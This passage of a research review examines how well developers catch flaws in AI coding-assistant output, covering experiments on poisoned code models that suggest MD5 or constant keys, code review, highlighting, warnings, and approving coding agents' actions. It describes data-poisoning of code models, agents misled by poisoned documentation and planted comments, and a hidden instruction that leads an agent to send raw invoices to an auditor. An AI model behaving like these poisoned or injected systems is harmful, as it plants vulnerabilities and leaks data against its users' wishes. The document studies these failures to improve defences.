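Oh and colleagues planted two flaws in the encryption task of their laboratory study, a constant key that looked random and the openly named ECB mode. Of the 20 developers with a poisoned tool, 11 accepted both flaws, seven accepted neither, and two accepted only the key. Developers therefore accepted the key slightly more often, as one would expect if a random-looking string hides a flaw better than a name does. But a difference of two developers is weak evidence for this, with a p-value of 0.5 on McNemar's exact test, which compares two outcomes in the same people.

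A larger sample would not solve the problem, because the two flaws differ in more than appearance. Developers without a tool also wrote constant keys more often than they used ECB, and a constant key is harder to fix than ECB because the program has to store the replacement key safely.

In the survey, by contrast, respondents found the key management flaw more often than the encryption flaw. The two results don't contradict each other, because the survey tested recognition and the laboratory study tested what people did while trying to finish a task. Neither study isolates the effect of visibility on detection.

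To do that, researchers could give half the participants a constant key that looks random and the other half an obvious placeholder, such as a run of consecutive digits. The broken rule and the repair would be the same for both groups. Oh and colleagues used only the random-looking key.

### A famous flaw and an unfamiliar one

Code-review experiments come closer to a proper test, because researchers can vary the flaw while keeping the code nearly the same. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues recruited 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The invitation described research on improving code review and did not mention security.

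Each reviewer received one of two versions at random. In one, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into an SQL query. In the other, it accepted a number without checking its range, so users could enter a negative number to gain an unintended benefit. Both flaws come from unchecked user input, both are simple to fix, and reviewers could see everything they needed in the code. But textbooks describe the SQL attack and a well-known web comic jokes about it, while reviewers had to work out for themselves what a negative number would do.

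Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 given code with the unchecked number, 14 (21%) found it, although the paper's text gives 18%. The difference of 44 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) of about 28 to 56 points, so the effect is large even at the low end. Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL flaw. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found, but their figure of 6.9 is an odds ratio.

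The researchers also put an ordinary bug in both versions to check that reviewers were making an effort. About half of each group found it (49% and 56%, not a significant difference). The groups therefore seem to have worked about equally hard, and the gap in detection comes from the flaws.

Reviewers who found the SQL flaw most often said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One called it "literally school example of SQL Injection". Those who never found the unchecked number mentioned a lack of attention, a focus on other parts of the code, or mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since 45 of the 66 reviewers given the unchecked number still hadn't found it after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability, compared with 15 of the 80 given the SQL flaw.

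However, the two flaws in the experiment differed in two ways. The SQL flaw was well known and was in a line that reviewers could point to, while the other was unfamiliar and consisted of a missing check. Testing a well-known omission, such as a page that never asks for a password, would help separate the effects of familiarity and visibility. Without such a test, we can only say that a well-known flaw in a visible line is much easier to find than an unfamiliar missing check.

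The detection rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because Braz and colleagues excluded people who skipped or skimmed the review, and everyone else had the job of finding faults. Even so, 28 of 80 reviewers missed a textbook example of SQL injection on their first reading. In the laboratory study, most developers submitted code with the same kind of flaw, whether or not they had a tool. It seems to help much more that a flaw is well known when people are checking code than when they are trying to get a program to work.

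### In the first file or the last

An overlapping team ran a separate experiment on the position of files in a review. Code-review tools usually list changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files contained a bug. About half the reviewers saw one of these files first and the other last, and the rest saw the reverse. The researchers renamed the files to swap their positions, so the order looked natural.

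Both bugs were pricing errors, not security flaws. In one, the documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was in code that adjusted shipping costs by country. The British case lacked a `break`, the statement that ends a case in Java, so the program continued into the default case and doubled the cost.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | p |
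|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount limit | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.35 |

For the discount bug, Fregnan and colleagues report that the last position lowered the odds of detection by 64%. This corresponds to a drop in probability from 61% to 36%, which is substantial given that the code was the same. For the missing `break`, detection was also lower in the last position, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

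Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of mental effort to find. To find the wrong discount limit, a reviewer has to read the documentation, understand the condition and compare the two. A missing `break` is a pattern people can recognise without knowing what the program is for. One participant who found it wrote, "I am accustomed to looking for break statements on every switch expression".

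This is plausible, and it would mean that tired or inattentive readers still catch flaws they know by sight, but the data don't establish it. Although one effect is statistically significant and the other is not, a rough test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.25, so position may have affected both bugs to a similar degree.

The researchers also recorded which files were on the screen. Reviewers had the first file in view for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This supports the idea that attention declines, although the first file may also stay on the screen while a reviewer is getting started. Most participants were unaware of any effect, so they had no reason to start with the last file. After seeing the answers, 77 of the 106 said that the position of the discount bug had made no difference to whether they found it.

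The evidence for a position effect is weaker outside the laboratory. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) and found that later files received fewer review comments, even after accounting for change size. But a file with few comments may have few problems. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. They identified bug fixes from words such as "bug" and "fix" in developers' descriptions. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position.

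The measure is loose, since it labels more than half of all files as buggy. A file can be in thirtieth place only if the pull request is large, so the comparison mixes position with size. The overall association was very weak (a correlation of 0.022) and was statistically significant only because the sample was very large. Position may matter a lot for a hard-to-spot bug in an experiment but explain little of what goes wrong in real projects, where the code differs in many other ways.

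These results apply only loosely to a poisoned suggestion that fits in one window. Someone who reads a dozen lines has little time to tire, and in the encryption task developers kept the constant key more often than the flawed mode, even though the key comes first in the function call. The position effect is more relevant when an assistant produces several files at once.

### Highlighting the doubtful parts

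A tool could make flaws more visible by marking the parts of a suggestion that deserve a second look. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to mark. A language model writes code in tokens, which can be words, symbols or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. One version of the tool highlighted tokens to which the model had given a low probability. The other highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers identified these by having six other people correct each suggestion beforehand and selecting every token that at least four of them had edited.

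Thirty employees of a large American technology company each solved three short Python problems, with ten minutes for each. They started each problem from a Codex suggestion that contained errors. One problem had no highlights, another had low-probability highlights and the third had edit-based highlights, in random order.

| Measure (average) | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
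| Time per problem | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

People worked faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones (p = 0.003). The speed advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant. Many participants ran out of time, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

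Programmers would have changed some of the tokens in the last row even without highlights. Without them, they left 54% of the tokens in the edit-based set unchanged, so highlighting made a real difference there. They left 77% of the low-probability set unchanged, almost the same as with highlights. Highlights changed people's behaviour only when they fell on something that looked worth changing. The low-probability version often marked correct words such as `class` and `return`, and one participant saw so many highlights that he treated them as noise.

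The edit-based version had an unusual advantage because the researchers built it from corrections to the same suggestions participants received. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues think companies could train such a tool on records of how users change suggestions, but did not build one. They also didn't test security, so we can only infer how well highlights work against planted flaws.

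### Flaws the model is sure about

Highlighting low-probability tokens would probably miss many planted flaws, because poisoning trains the model to prefer the flawed code. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens with a probability below about 69%, while the models that Schuster and colleagues tampered with usually gave the attacker's option a probability of 30–100%. That threshold would mark some of the attacker's suggestions but miss the most probable ones. Even the marked suggestions would appear among many highlights on harmless code, which programmers soon learn to ignore.

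The same weakness exists without an attacker. The probability reflects how common a piece of code is in its context, and insecure code can be very common. A model that has seen many examples of ECB mode may suggest it with confidence, but may be unsure what to name a new variable because many names would work equally well.

Highlights based on likely edits have a different weakness, which Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. Programmers don't change mistakes they don't notice, so the tool learns that the code needs no attention and would work best on errors people already catch. In the laboratory study, each of the four planted flaws was avoided by at most three of the ten developers who had the code generation tool. The highlighting rule required edits by two-thirds of programmers, so a tool that learned from these developers would have marked none of the flaws.

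Highlights may also make people less careful with unmarked code. Several participants assumed it was correct, and one said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". But their edits don't clearly show this effect. Programmers with edit-based highlights left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged, while those without highlights left 79% of all tokens unchanged. However, the 79% includes the tokens that most needed changing. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers without highlights also left unchanged about 87% of the tokens that edit-based highlights would not have marked.

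One task was to convert a number to base 7. The suggested code added an unwanted zero to the end of every answer and also handled one special case wrongly. The edit-based version highlighted only the zero. A programmer who deleted it would pass all the tests the researchers had provided, but the special case would still fail. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted this half-repaired program, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of 11 with none. These shares are similar, but the people with edit-based highlights submitted the faulty program sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 in the other two groups. With so few people, this is only a hint that they relied on the highlights to tell them when they had finished.

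The tool didn't mark the special case because the code for it was missing, so there was no line to highlight. The check on the number in the review experiment was also missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin near places where something may be missing, though the tool would first have to work out what is missing.

A code scanner could highlight code without relying on the model's confidence or on programmers' past edits. This would suit flaws that fit a known pattern, including most of those in the laboratory study. It would help much less with an unfamiliar omission, the kind of flaw human reviewers also found hardest.

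## Warnings, guidelines and instructions to think about security

Highlighting and scanners mark a place in the code, but the programmer must work out what is wrong there. Researchers have also asked programmers to think about security, warned them that a particular suggestion is bad, and given them published guidelines. Most of this research uses one task, storing passwords, so the experiments are fairly easy to compare but provide less evidence about other flaws.

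### A warning about a planted flaw

In their 2025 experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues had 76 freelancers work in an online laboratory under four conditions, three of them with the assistant that suggested MD5. They tested a security prompt, a warning that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and guidelines on password storage from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on web security, and NIST, the US standards agency.

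The prompts, warnings and guidelines all made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those notified about the insecure recommendation still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and often said they were confident in their choice.

The 32% is probably about six people, because four groups of equal size would have had 19 members each. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 19 is about 13% to 57%. In the laboratory study, developers who used the code generation tool and had no warning accepted 33 of 40 planted flaws. The warning therefore seems to have helped, but the tasks and tools differ too much to say by how much.

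Some people overlook warnings, and others notice them but don't bother to fix the code. These developers believed the weak code was good enough, so a larger or more frequent warning would probably not have changed their minds.

Developers might believe MD5 protects passwords because the stored value looks like nonsense and the usual advice to hash passwords is correct, though incomplete. A warning that only calls the suggestion insecure leaves them to work out how a thief could still recover the passwords. Researchers could test whether this keeps developers from rejecting the suggestion by comparing such a warning with one that explains the attack.

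### Instructions before AI assistants

For an earlier study, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong*, researchers gave 20 students a working day to add registration and login to a social network, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. The ten who were not told this all stored them in plain text. Five of those ten used Spring, a Java framework with a ready-made class for storing passwords securely, but developers have to choose to use that class. The researchers looked for a framework that protected passwords by default and found none.

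Security knowledge did not explain which students succeeded. Some who understood security well did not apply what they knew, and some who knew very little submitted secure code. Most students, including those given the security instruction, concentrated on getting the program to work and added security as an afterthought.

According to The Register (2019), the researchers suspected that the students had neglected security because they knew they were in a study, so they posed as a company for the next experiment. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) hired freelancers for either €100 or €200 and told some of them to store passwords securely. The higher payment made no difference to security, but the instruction did. Danilova and colleagues later replicated the experiment, this time telling participants it was a study, and also found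 that the instruction had a large effect.

Telling programmers to think about security can't give them knowledge they lack, however. Sophos News (2019) reports that eight of the 43 freelancers in the 2019 experiment stored passwords in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. One of them argued that it was "very tough to decrypt". Only 15 of the 43 added a salt.

### The same instruction with an assistant

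Yardim and colleagues repeated these experiments after ChatGPT had become popular, with 21 students in a laboratory in 2023 and 80 freelancers online in 2024. Participants could use any assistant, and the researchers did not tamper with any. One group received no extra instruction. A second read "Please use an AI Tool of your choice", a third read "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and a fourth read both.

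The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7 on the scale from the earlier password studies. Unsalted MD5 gets 1 point, and bcrypt with its usual settings, which the researchers treat as the industry standard, gets 6. If a freelancer's program stored passwords in plain text or Base64, the researchers asked for a secure version, so most of these freelancers have two scores. The counts in the table come from the individual results and leave out two freelancers whose programs did not work.

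| Freelancers' instructions | Average first score | Average final score | First score of 0 | First score of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 3.4 | 17 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Store securely | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The security instruction had about the same effect as it did before AI assistants. After correction for multiple comparisons, first scores were significantly higher with the security instruction alone (p = 0.006) and with both instructions (p = 0.048) than with no instructions. But only 19 of the 40 people with the security instruction reached the industry standard on their first attempt.

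Freelancers overestimated how much they would have done for security without being asked. Of the 40 who were given the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. Of the 38 working programs from freelancers who were not given it, only six initially protected the passwords at all.

Yardim and colleagues conclude that telling people to use AI did not make the security instruction less effective. The group given both instructions scored somewhat lower than the group given only the security instruction, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate drop in effectiveness.

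They also conclude that assistants improved security when developers had both instructions. In that group, the 13 people who used an assistant averaged 4.6 on their first submission, and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9 (reported p = 0.014). But participants chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI. Six of the seven who didn't follow it also submitted unprotected passwords, so some of them may have paid little attention to the task description. Three of those six said they had thought their first version was secure, which suggests that a lack of knowledge also played a part.

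The group given only the security instruction offers a fairer comparison, because its members weren't told to use an assistant. The 11 who used one averaged 4.2, and the nine who didn't averaged 3.7. An assistant may have helped a little, but the gap is far smaller than in the group given both instructions.

Both uninstructed and instructed freelancers scored higher than their counterparts in 2019, and Yardim and colleagues attribute the higher scores to AI. That explanation is doubtful for the uninstructed group, because three of the four people who protected passwords at first had not used an assistant. The two experiments also recruited on different platforms, five years apart.

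In the two groups with a security instruction, 24 freelancers used an ordinary assistant. Eight of them (33%) first submitted weak password storage: six used a fast hash without a salt, and two left the passwords unprotected. The close match with the 32% from the 2025 experiment is partly luck, but it shows that developers produce weak password storage at a substantial rate without an attacker. Some of the people who accepted the weak suggestion in 2025 might have written something similar anyway.

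### When the secure version is more trouble

Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study showed why people with a security instruction and a helpful assistant still ended up with weak code. Four of the five students with both instructions submitted working programs that hashed the password. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to three of them, but bcrypt needed an extra library, and only one of the three submitted it. Another didn't want to use a library and asked for a version in pure Java. ChatGPT's answer used SHA-256, a fast hash, with a salt, and scored five points. The third had trouble importing bcrypt, told ChatGPT that adding libraries wasn't possible, and received SHA-256 without a salt, which scored two.

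The two who switched did so to solve a set-up problem, not because they had forgotten about security, and the change made the program weaker. A developer warned about MD5 might likewise try bcrypt, run into an import error and go back to something that compiles. MD5 and SHA-256 come with Java, so an attacker who plants a weak hash is offering the more convenient option. A warning would probably help more if it included a replacement that ran without set-up.

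### A second request after the work is done

In the 2024 freelancer study, 41 people learned that something was wrong with code they had already written when the researchers asked them for a secure version. Thirty-five resubmitted, and average scores rose sharply in the two groups that had not received a security instruction at the start.

The individual results are more mixed, as 16 of the 41 (39%) still had weak storage after a direct request to fix it. Eight of these submitted a fast hash without a salt, including two who used MD5. The other eight ended with Base64, either because they resubmitted it or because they declined to change anything. Of the remaining 25, 19 reached the industry standard and six scored four or five points.

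The six who declined gave reasons similar to those in the 2025 experiment. Three were confident that the password was "encrypted", although they had only encoded it in Base64. One thought the database had encrypted it. The other two pointed out that it was encoded or said that Base64 was secure. They seem to have understood the request and concluded that they had already met it.

The group without an initial instruction ended with a higher average (5.2) than the group that had the security instruction from the start (4.6). Chance could explain this, but the late request has two advantages. It comes when the program already works, so programmers can concentrate on security. It also goes only to people whose code is unprotected, so it implies that there is a problem. The group that had to use AI improved less, to an average of 3.4. Seven of its 19 members reached the industry standard, compared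 with 13 of 19 in the group without an initial instruction, but this difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.10 on Fisher's exact test).

### Advice from the assistant itself

Ordinary assistants sometimes give security advice unprompted. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 102 that mentioned security. In 69 of them, ChatGPT raised the subject without being asked directly. Most of these remarks were broad, such as a closing reminder about privacy, but 24 included details specific to the user's program. Only 14 of the 69 led users to ask more about security. In one, a user read about prepared statements and asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code with them. Others may have used the advice without asking anything further.

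Two of the students Yardim and colleagues observed clearly did not use the security advice they received. One asked ChatGPT about password validation and got several suggestions, including bcrypt. The student adopted all of them except bcrypt, and said afterwards that they would have stored the password securely at a company. The other had been told to store passwords securely. While asking about something else, this student received a recommendation to hash and salt passwords, but carried on trying to make the program work.

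Programmers using a poisoned assistant can't rely on this kind of advice. An attacker who trains a model to suggest MD5 could also train it to leave out any mention of bcrypt, or to reassure programmers who ask about security.

### Guidelines and checklists

A guideline gives developers the knowledge they need to act on a plain instruction to think about security. The only person in the 2026 study to score seven points was a student who read OWASP's page on password storage. The page recommended Argon2id, a hash function that uses a lot of memory to make stolen passwords harder to crack, but it contained no code. The student looked at a discussion on the programming forum Stack Overflow, then asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id" and pasted the answer.

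The guideline determined which function to use, and the assistant only had to supply the code. This would give some protection against a planted flaw, because a developer who had asked for Argon2 would be puzzled to receive MD5. But an attacker could plant a subtler flaw in the Argon2 code, such as a fixed salt, and the guideline would then help only if the developer checked the code against it.

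This student already knew about hashing and salting and looked for more without being told to. People who don't know there is a problem have no reason to look for a guideline. In the 2017 experiment, differing standards and recommendations also frustrated students by making it hard to decide what to do. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* studied whether writing a specification would make developers think about security. Some recognised the threats when they had time to reflect, but their knowledge of good practice was out of date. The paper concludes that lists of what developers must do aren't working, and that password storage needs mechanisms that developers can use easily.

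Code-review experiments point in a similar direction. In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked some of their 150 participants to focus on security while reviewing code, and also gave some of those a security checklist. The researchers estimated that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. The checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. The reviewers seem to have already had much of the necessary knowledge but not used it until asked. This is consistent with the laboratory study, in which security specialists who knew about SQL injection still submitted injectable queries.

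A general request to think about security helps less when the flaw is unfamiliar. In the earlier review experiment by Braz and colleagues, most reviewers still missed the unchecked number after a warning that the code contained a vulnerability.

### What each one costs in attention

A reminder to think about security takes seconds to read, and it doesn't seem to have lengthened the freelancers' work in the 2026 study. The median time was about 4 hours 10 minutes with the security instruction alone and 4 hours 40 minutes with no instructions. These times are rough, because some run to nearly two days and must include breaks, and the median with no instructions may include time spent on the revised version.

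The larger problem is that programmers still don't know where to look after a reminder. Someone who takes it seriously has to check everything, and will mostly check for the flaws they have in mind, as participants in the study by Jost and colleagues seem to have done. A reminder may also lose its effect over time. Participants in the password experiments worked on a single project, so those experiments didn't test whether the same reminder would still work after many tasks.

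A specific warning saves the programmer from searching, but it interrupts even when it is wrong. Suppose a system flags nine out of ten planted flaws and wrongly flags one in 20 clean suggestions. If one suggestion in 100 contains a planted flaw, then among 1,000 suggestions the system flags nine of the ten flawed ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only about 15% of those 59 warnings are correct.

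A programmer who checks all 59 will spend most of that effort on clean code, and many people would soon stop checking. In the 2025 experiment, the warning about MD5 was correct, and developers had no history of false alarms to make them sceptical. A third of them still accepted a weak implementation, and the share would probably be higher if the warnings were often wrong.

Guidelines take the most time up front. The programmer has to find the right one, read it, choose between options and turn the advice into code, perhaps with a new library. This effort is worthwhile if the same problem comes up again, and an organisation can reduce it by doing the work once and giving everyone a tested function for storing passwords. Programmers would then have less reason to ask an assistant for that code.

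### Who knows that the suggestion is bad

Naiakshina and colleagues could warn developers about the MD5 suggestion because they had planted it, and they could send the later request to the freelancers because they had checked how each program stored the password. Outside an experiment, a person or a tool has to detect the flaw before a warning can appear, and a poisoning attack succeeds only if neither has done so.

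A scanner can recognise a flaw like MD5 from a known pattern. If the result is certain, the tool could block the suggestion or replace it with bcrypt, leaving the developer nothing to misjudge. Warnings are most useful when the result is uncertain and a person has to decide, but many of those warnings will be false. In the 2025 experiment, the warning was correct and developers were free to ignore it. A company using such a scanner would have little reason to let developers ignore a warning about MD5 for passwords, though it might for MD5 in general, since programs also use it for harmless purposes such as checking whether a file has changed.

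An attacker can also choose a flaw that scanners don't recognise, such as a missing check that depends on what the program is for. No tool would then have a basis for a specific warning. A company could attach a general caution to everything the assistant produces, but this would only be a reminder, because it would appear on clean and flawed code alike.

Warnings have a clearer role after someone has discovered an attack. The company behind the assistant could notify everyone who received the flawed code, including people who accepted it months earlier. GitHub already sends similar alerts when a project uses components with known vulnerabilities. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub*, which analysed the history of more than 50,000 code repositories, found that security alerts, security updates and code scanning all improved security, though by very different amounts. To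 notify users of a poisoned assistant, the company would need a record of which suggestions each user received, and someone would first have to recognise and report the flaw without a warning.

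## Reviewing the work of coding agents

In the experiments described so far, the programmer judged one piece of code at a time. Many programmers now give whole tasks to a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent reads the project, edits several files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when something fails. It may also stop to ask for permission to run a command or open a file. The programmer then reads a diff, a listing of the lines the agent added and removed.

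This leaves the programmer with far more code to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits (saved changes to a project) grew from a few hundred lines before agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. The figures are one person's estimate, reported second-hand. Someone reading that much code in a 40-hour week would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour and do nothing else.

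The programmer also wrote little or none of this code, so they have to work out what each line is for by reading it, when they would at least have decided that themselves if they had typed it.

A programmer can review every line of an agent's finished change correctly and still miss an attack, because some of what the agent does never appears in the diff. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords and send it to an outside server without changing the project's code. A command's effects may also be unclear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

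### Experiments with tampered agents

A limited search up to October 2026 found no controlled experiment in which researchers secretly planted a flaw in a coding agent's multi-file change, or a harmful command in its approval requests, and counted how many programmers noticed.

In the closest study, *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online, each of whom completed three tasks with an agent. The researchers had tampered with the agents in all nine scenarios, which ranged from choosing job candidates to booking travel. Participants received one of three kinds of warning: a single notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or a dialog that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

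Of the people who took part, 8.6% noticed something with the single notice, 20% with the reminders and 25% with the interruptions. The share who could also describe the attack correctly was 2.7% with the single notice and 17.2% with the interruptions.

These rates are uncertain because the paper's numbers conflict. The method section describes three groups of about 100 people, but the results table has groups of 183, 60 and 60. The rates in that table imply that about 43 people noticed an attack, while another table lists 85. Most people missed the attacks by either count, since 85 out of 303 is only 28%.

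Two of the scenarios involved code. In one, participants asked an agent which library to use for a new function, and it recommended a malicious Python package because the researchers had poisoned the documents it searched. In the other, a planted comment misled the agent that participants used to assess a job candidate's code. IT professionals noticed the malicious package 0% of the time, compared with 8.1% for other participants, and the misleading assessment 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.5%.

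Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages would fit groups of about 22 professionals and 37 others, and at those sizes neither difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.29 for the package). The results give no sign that technical expertise helped, but they don't show that it did harm.

These agents gave people advice or text to use, as Ryu and colleagues' tampered ChatGPT did, and nobody had to review a set of changed files. The malicious package is still relevant because a coding agent could install such a package itself, and the programmer would see only a request to run the installation command.

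### Understanding code the agent wrote

To find a flaw in a large change, a reviewer usually has to understand what the code does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code an agent wrote for them. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a tic-tac-toe variant as a web game. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

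Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program, mostly without seeing it. Some were about which functions it contained, and others were about what would happen if a particular piece of it changed. Students with the agent had built more accurate games in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions (by more than 0.8 standard deviations, p < 0.002). When all the students then had to extend their programs using only the chatbot, the agent group did little better than the other group, despite starting from better code.

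Balepur and colleagues also compared the ways students handled the agent's edits. The rows in this table overlap because a student could use more than one way.

| How students handled edits | Students | Average comprehension score | Average score on earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another request, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Changed or rejected edits | 15 | 66% | 68% |
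| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Among the students who used a coding agent, those who reviewed the code file by file understood their programs best, but there were only seven of them, and they already knew more about web programming. Even they scored lower on average than the chatbot group. Reviewing code carefully may therefore give people a weaker grasp of it than writing it does.

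Some students said they did not want to review the changes because they could see the game working. Developers in the laboratory study treated generated snippets similarly.

The experiment did not measure how well people find security flaws. Reviewers normally have the code in front of them, while these students had to answer partly from memory. Reviewers also need to know about the type of flaw involved. Understanding the program probably matters most when the flaw is a missing check.

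In the agent group, students with weak web skills produced games about as accurate as those of students with strong skills, but understood their games less well. A team leader who sees only working code would have trouble telling which kind of student had reviewed it.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Students working for course credit may be less careful than professionals. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience use agents on tasks of their own choosing. "Vibe" refers to vibe coding, in which people trust the AI without carefully reviewing its code.

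Nine of the 13 developers were working in their own field, and all of them reviewed every change the agent made. Three were working on something unfamiliar. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly for explanations. In a separate survey of 99 experienced developers, respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

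These developers were much more careful than most of those in the poisoning experiments. But they knew researchers were watching, most were thinking aloud about work they cared about, and the sessions lasted only 45 minutes. Huang and colleagues planted no flaws, so they could see that developers read the changes but could not tell what the developers missed. Several of the developers' methods, such as trying out the interface and running tests, would not reveal any of the five planted flaws described earlier. The three developers on unfamiliar tasks relied most on such methods and were also the least likely to know which lines were dangerous.

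Reviewers also seem to adjust their effort to the subject of a change. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) analysed pull requests that agents had written on GitHub and found that human reviewers took longer over security-related changes and held them to stricter standards. This extra scrutiny may help catch flaws in changes to a login system, but an attacker could plant the flaw in a change that doesn't look like security work, such as a new search page with a database query vulnerable to injection.

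### Approving actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half used agents every day. The researchers asked how carefully people reviewed code and how often they approved seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review.

About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other 97 respondents, 65 (67%) said the same, which is not significantly different. The share who often approved a given type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

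Inspecting diffs was a partial exception. People who inspected them were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that people who like to check things tend both to inspect diffs and to review closely before approving.

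Respondents who had heard about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who had not. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. People who give agents more freedom may also have seen worrying practices in their own projects, such as agents writing passwords or keys directly into code.

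Of 202 respondents, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody in the survey faced a harmful request, so the 61% is not an estimate of how many developers would approve one. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without much thought can be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues did not ask whether people had already set up lists of permitted commands. Programmers' answers in the earlier survey about trust were a poor guide to what developers did in the laboratory, and the figures here could be too high or too low.

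Usage data have a similar limitation. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are presumably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, users who rejected only the harmful ones would still approve 99.9%. Interviews give a clearer sign of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off.

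*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports fall into both groups). People are more likely to report problems than uneventful sessions, so these counts are weak evidence of how often approval fails.

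### When people judge harmful requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve harmful requests from an agent, though not in programming. Its 80 volunteers judged requests in tasks such as handling email and purchasing. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note led the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient was correct and the file name looked ordinary, so the request seemed harmless to anyone who didn't know how the agent had made the file.

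Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The researchers varied how much the prompt showed, with 20 people in each group.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
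| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
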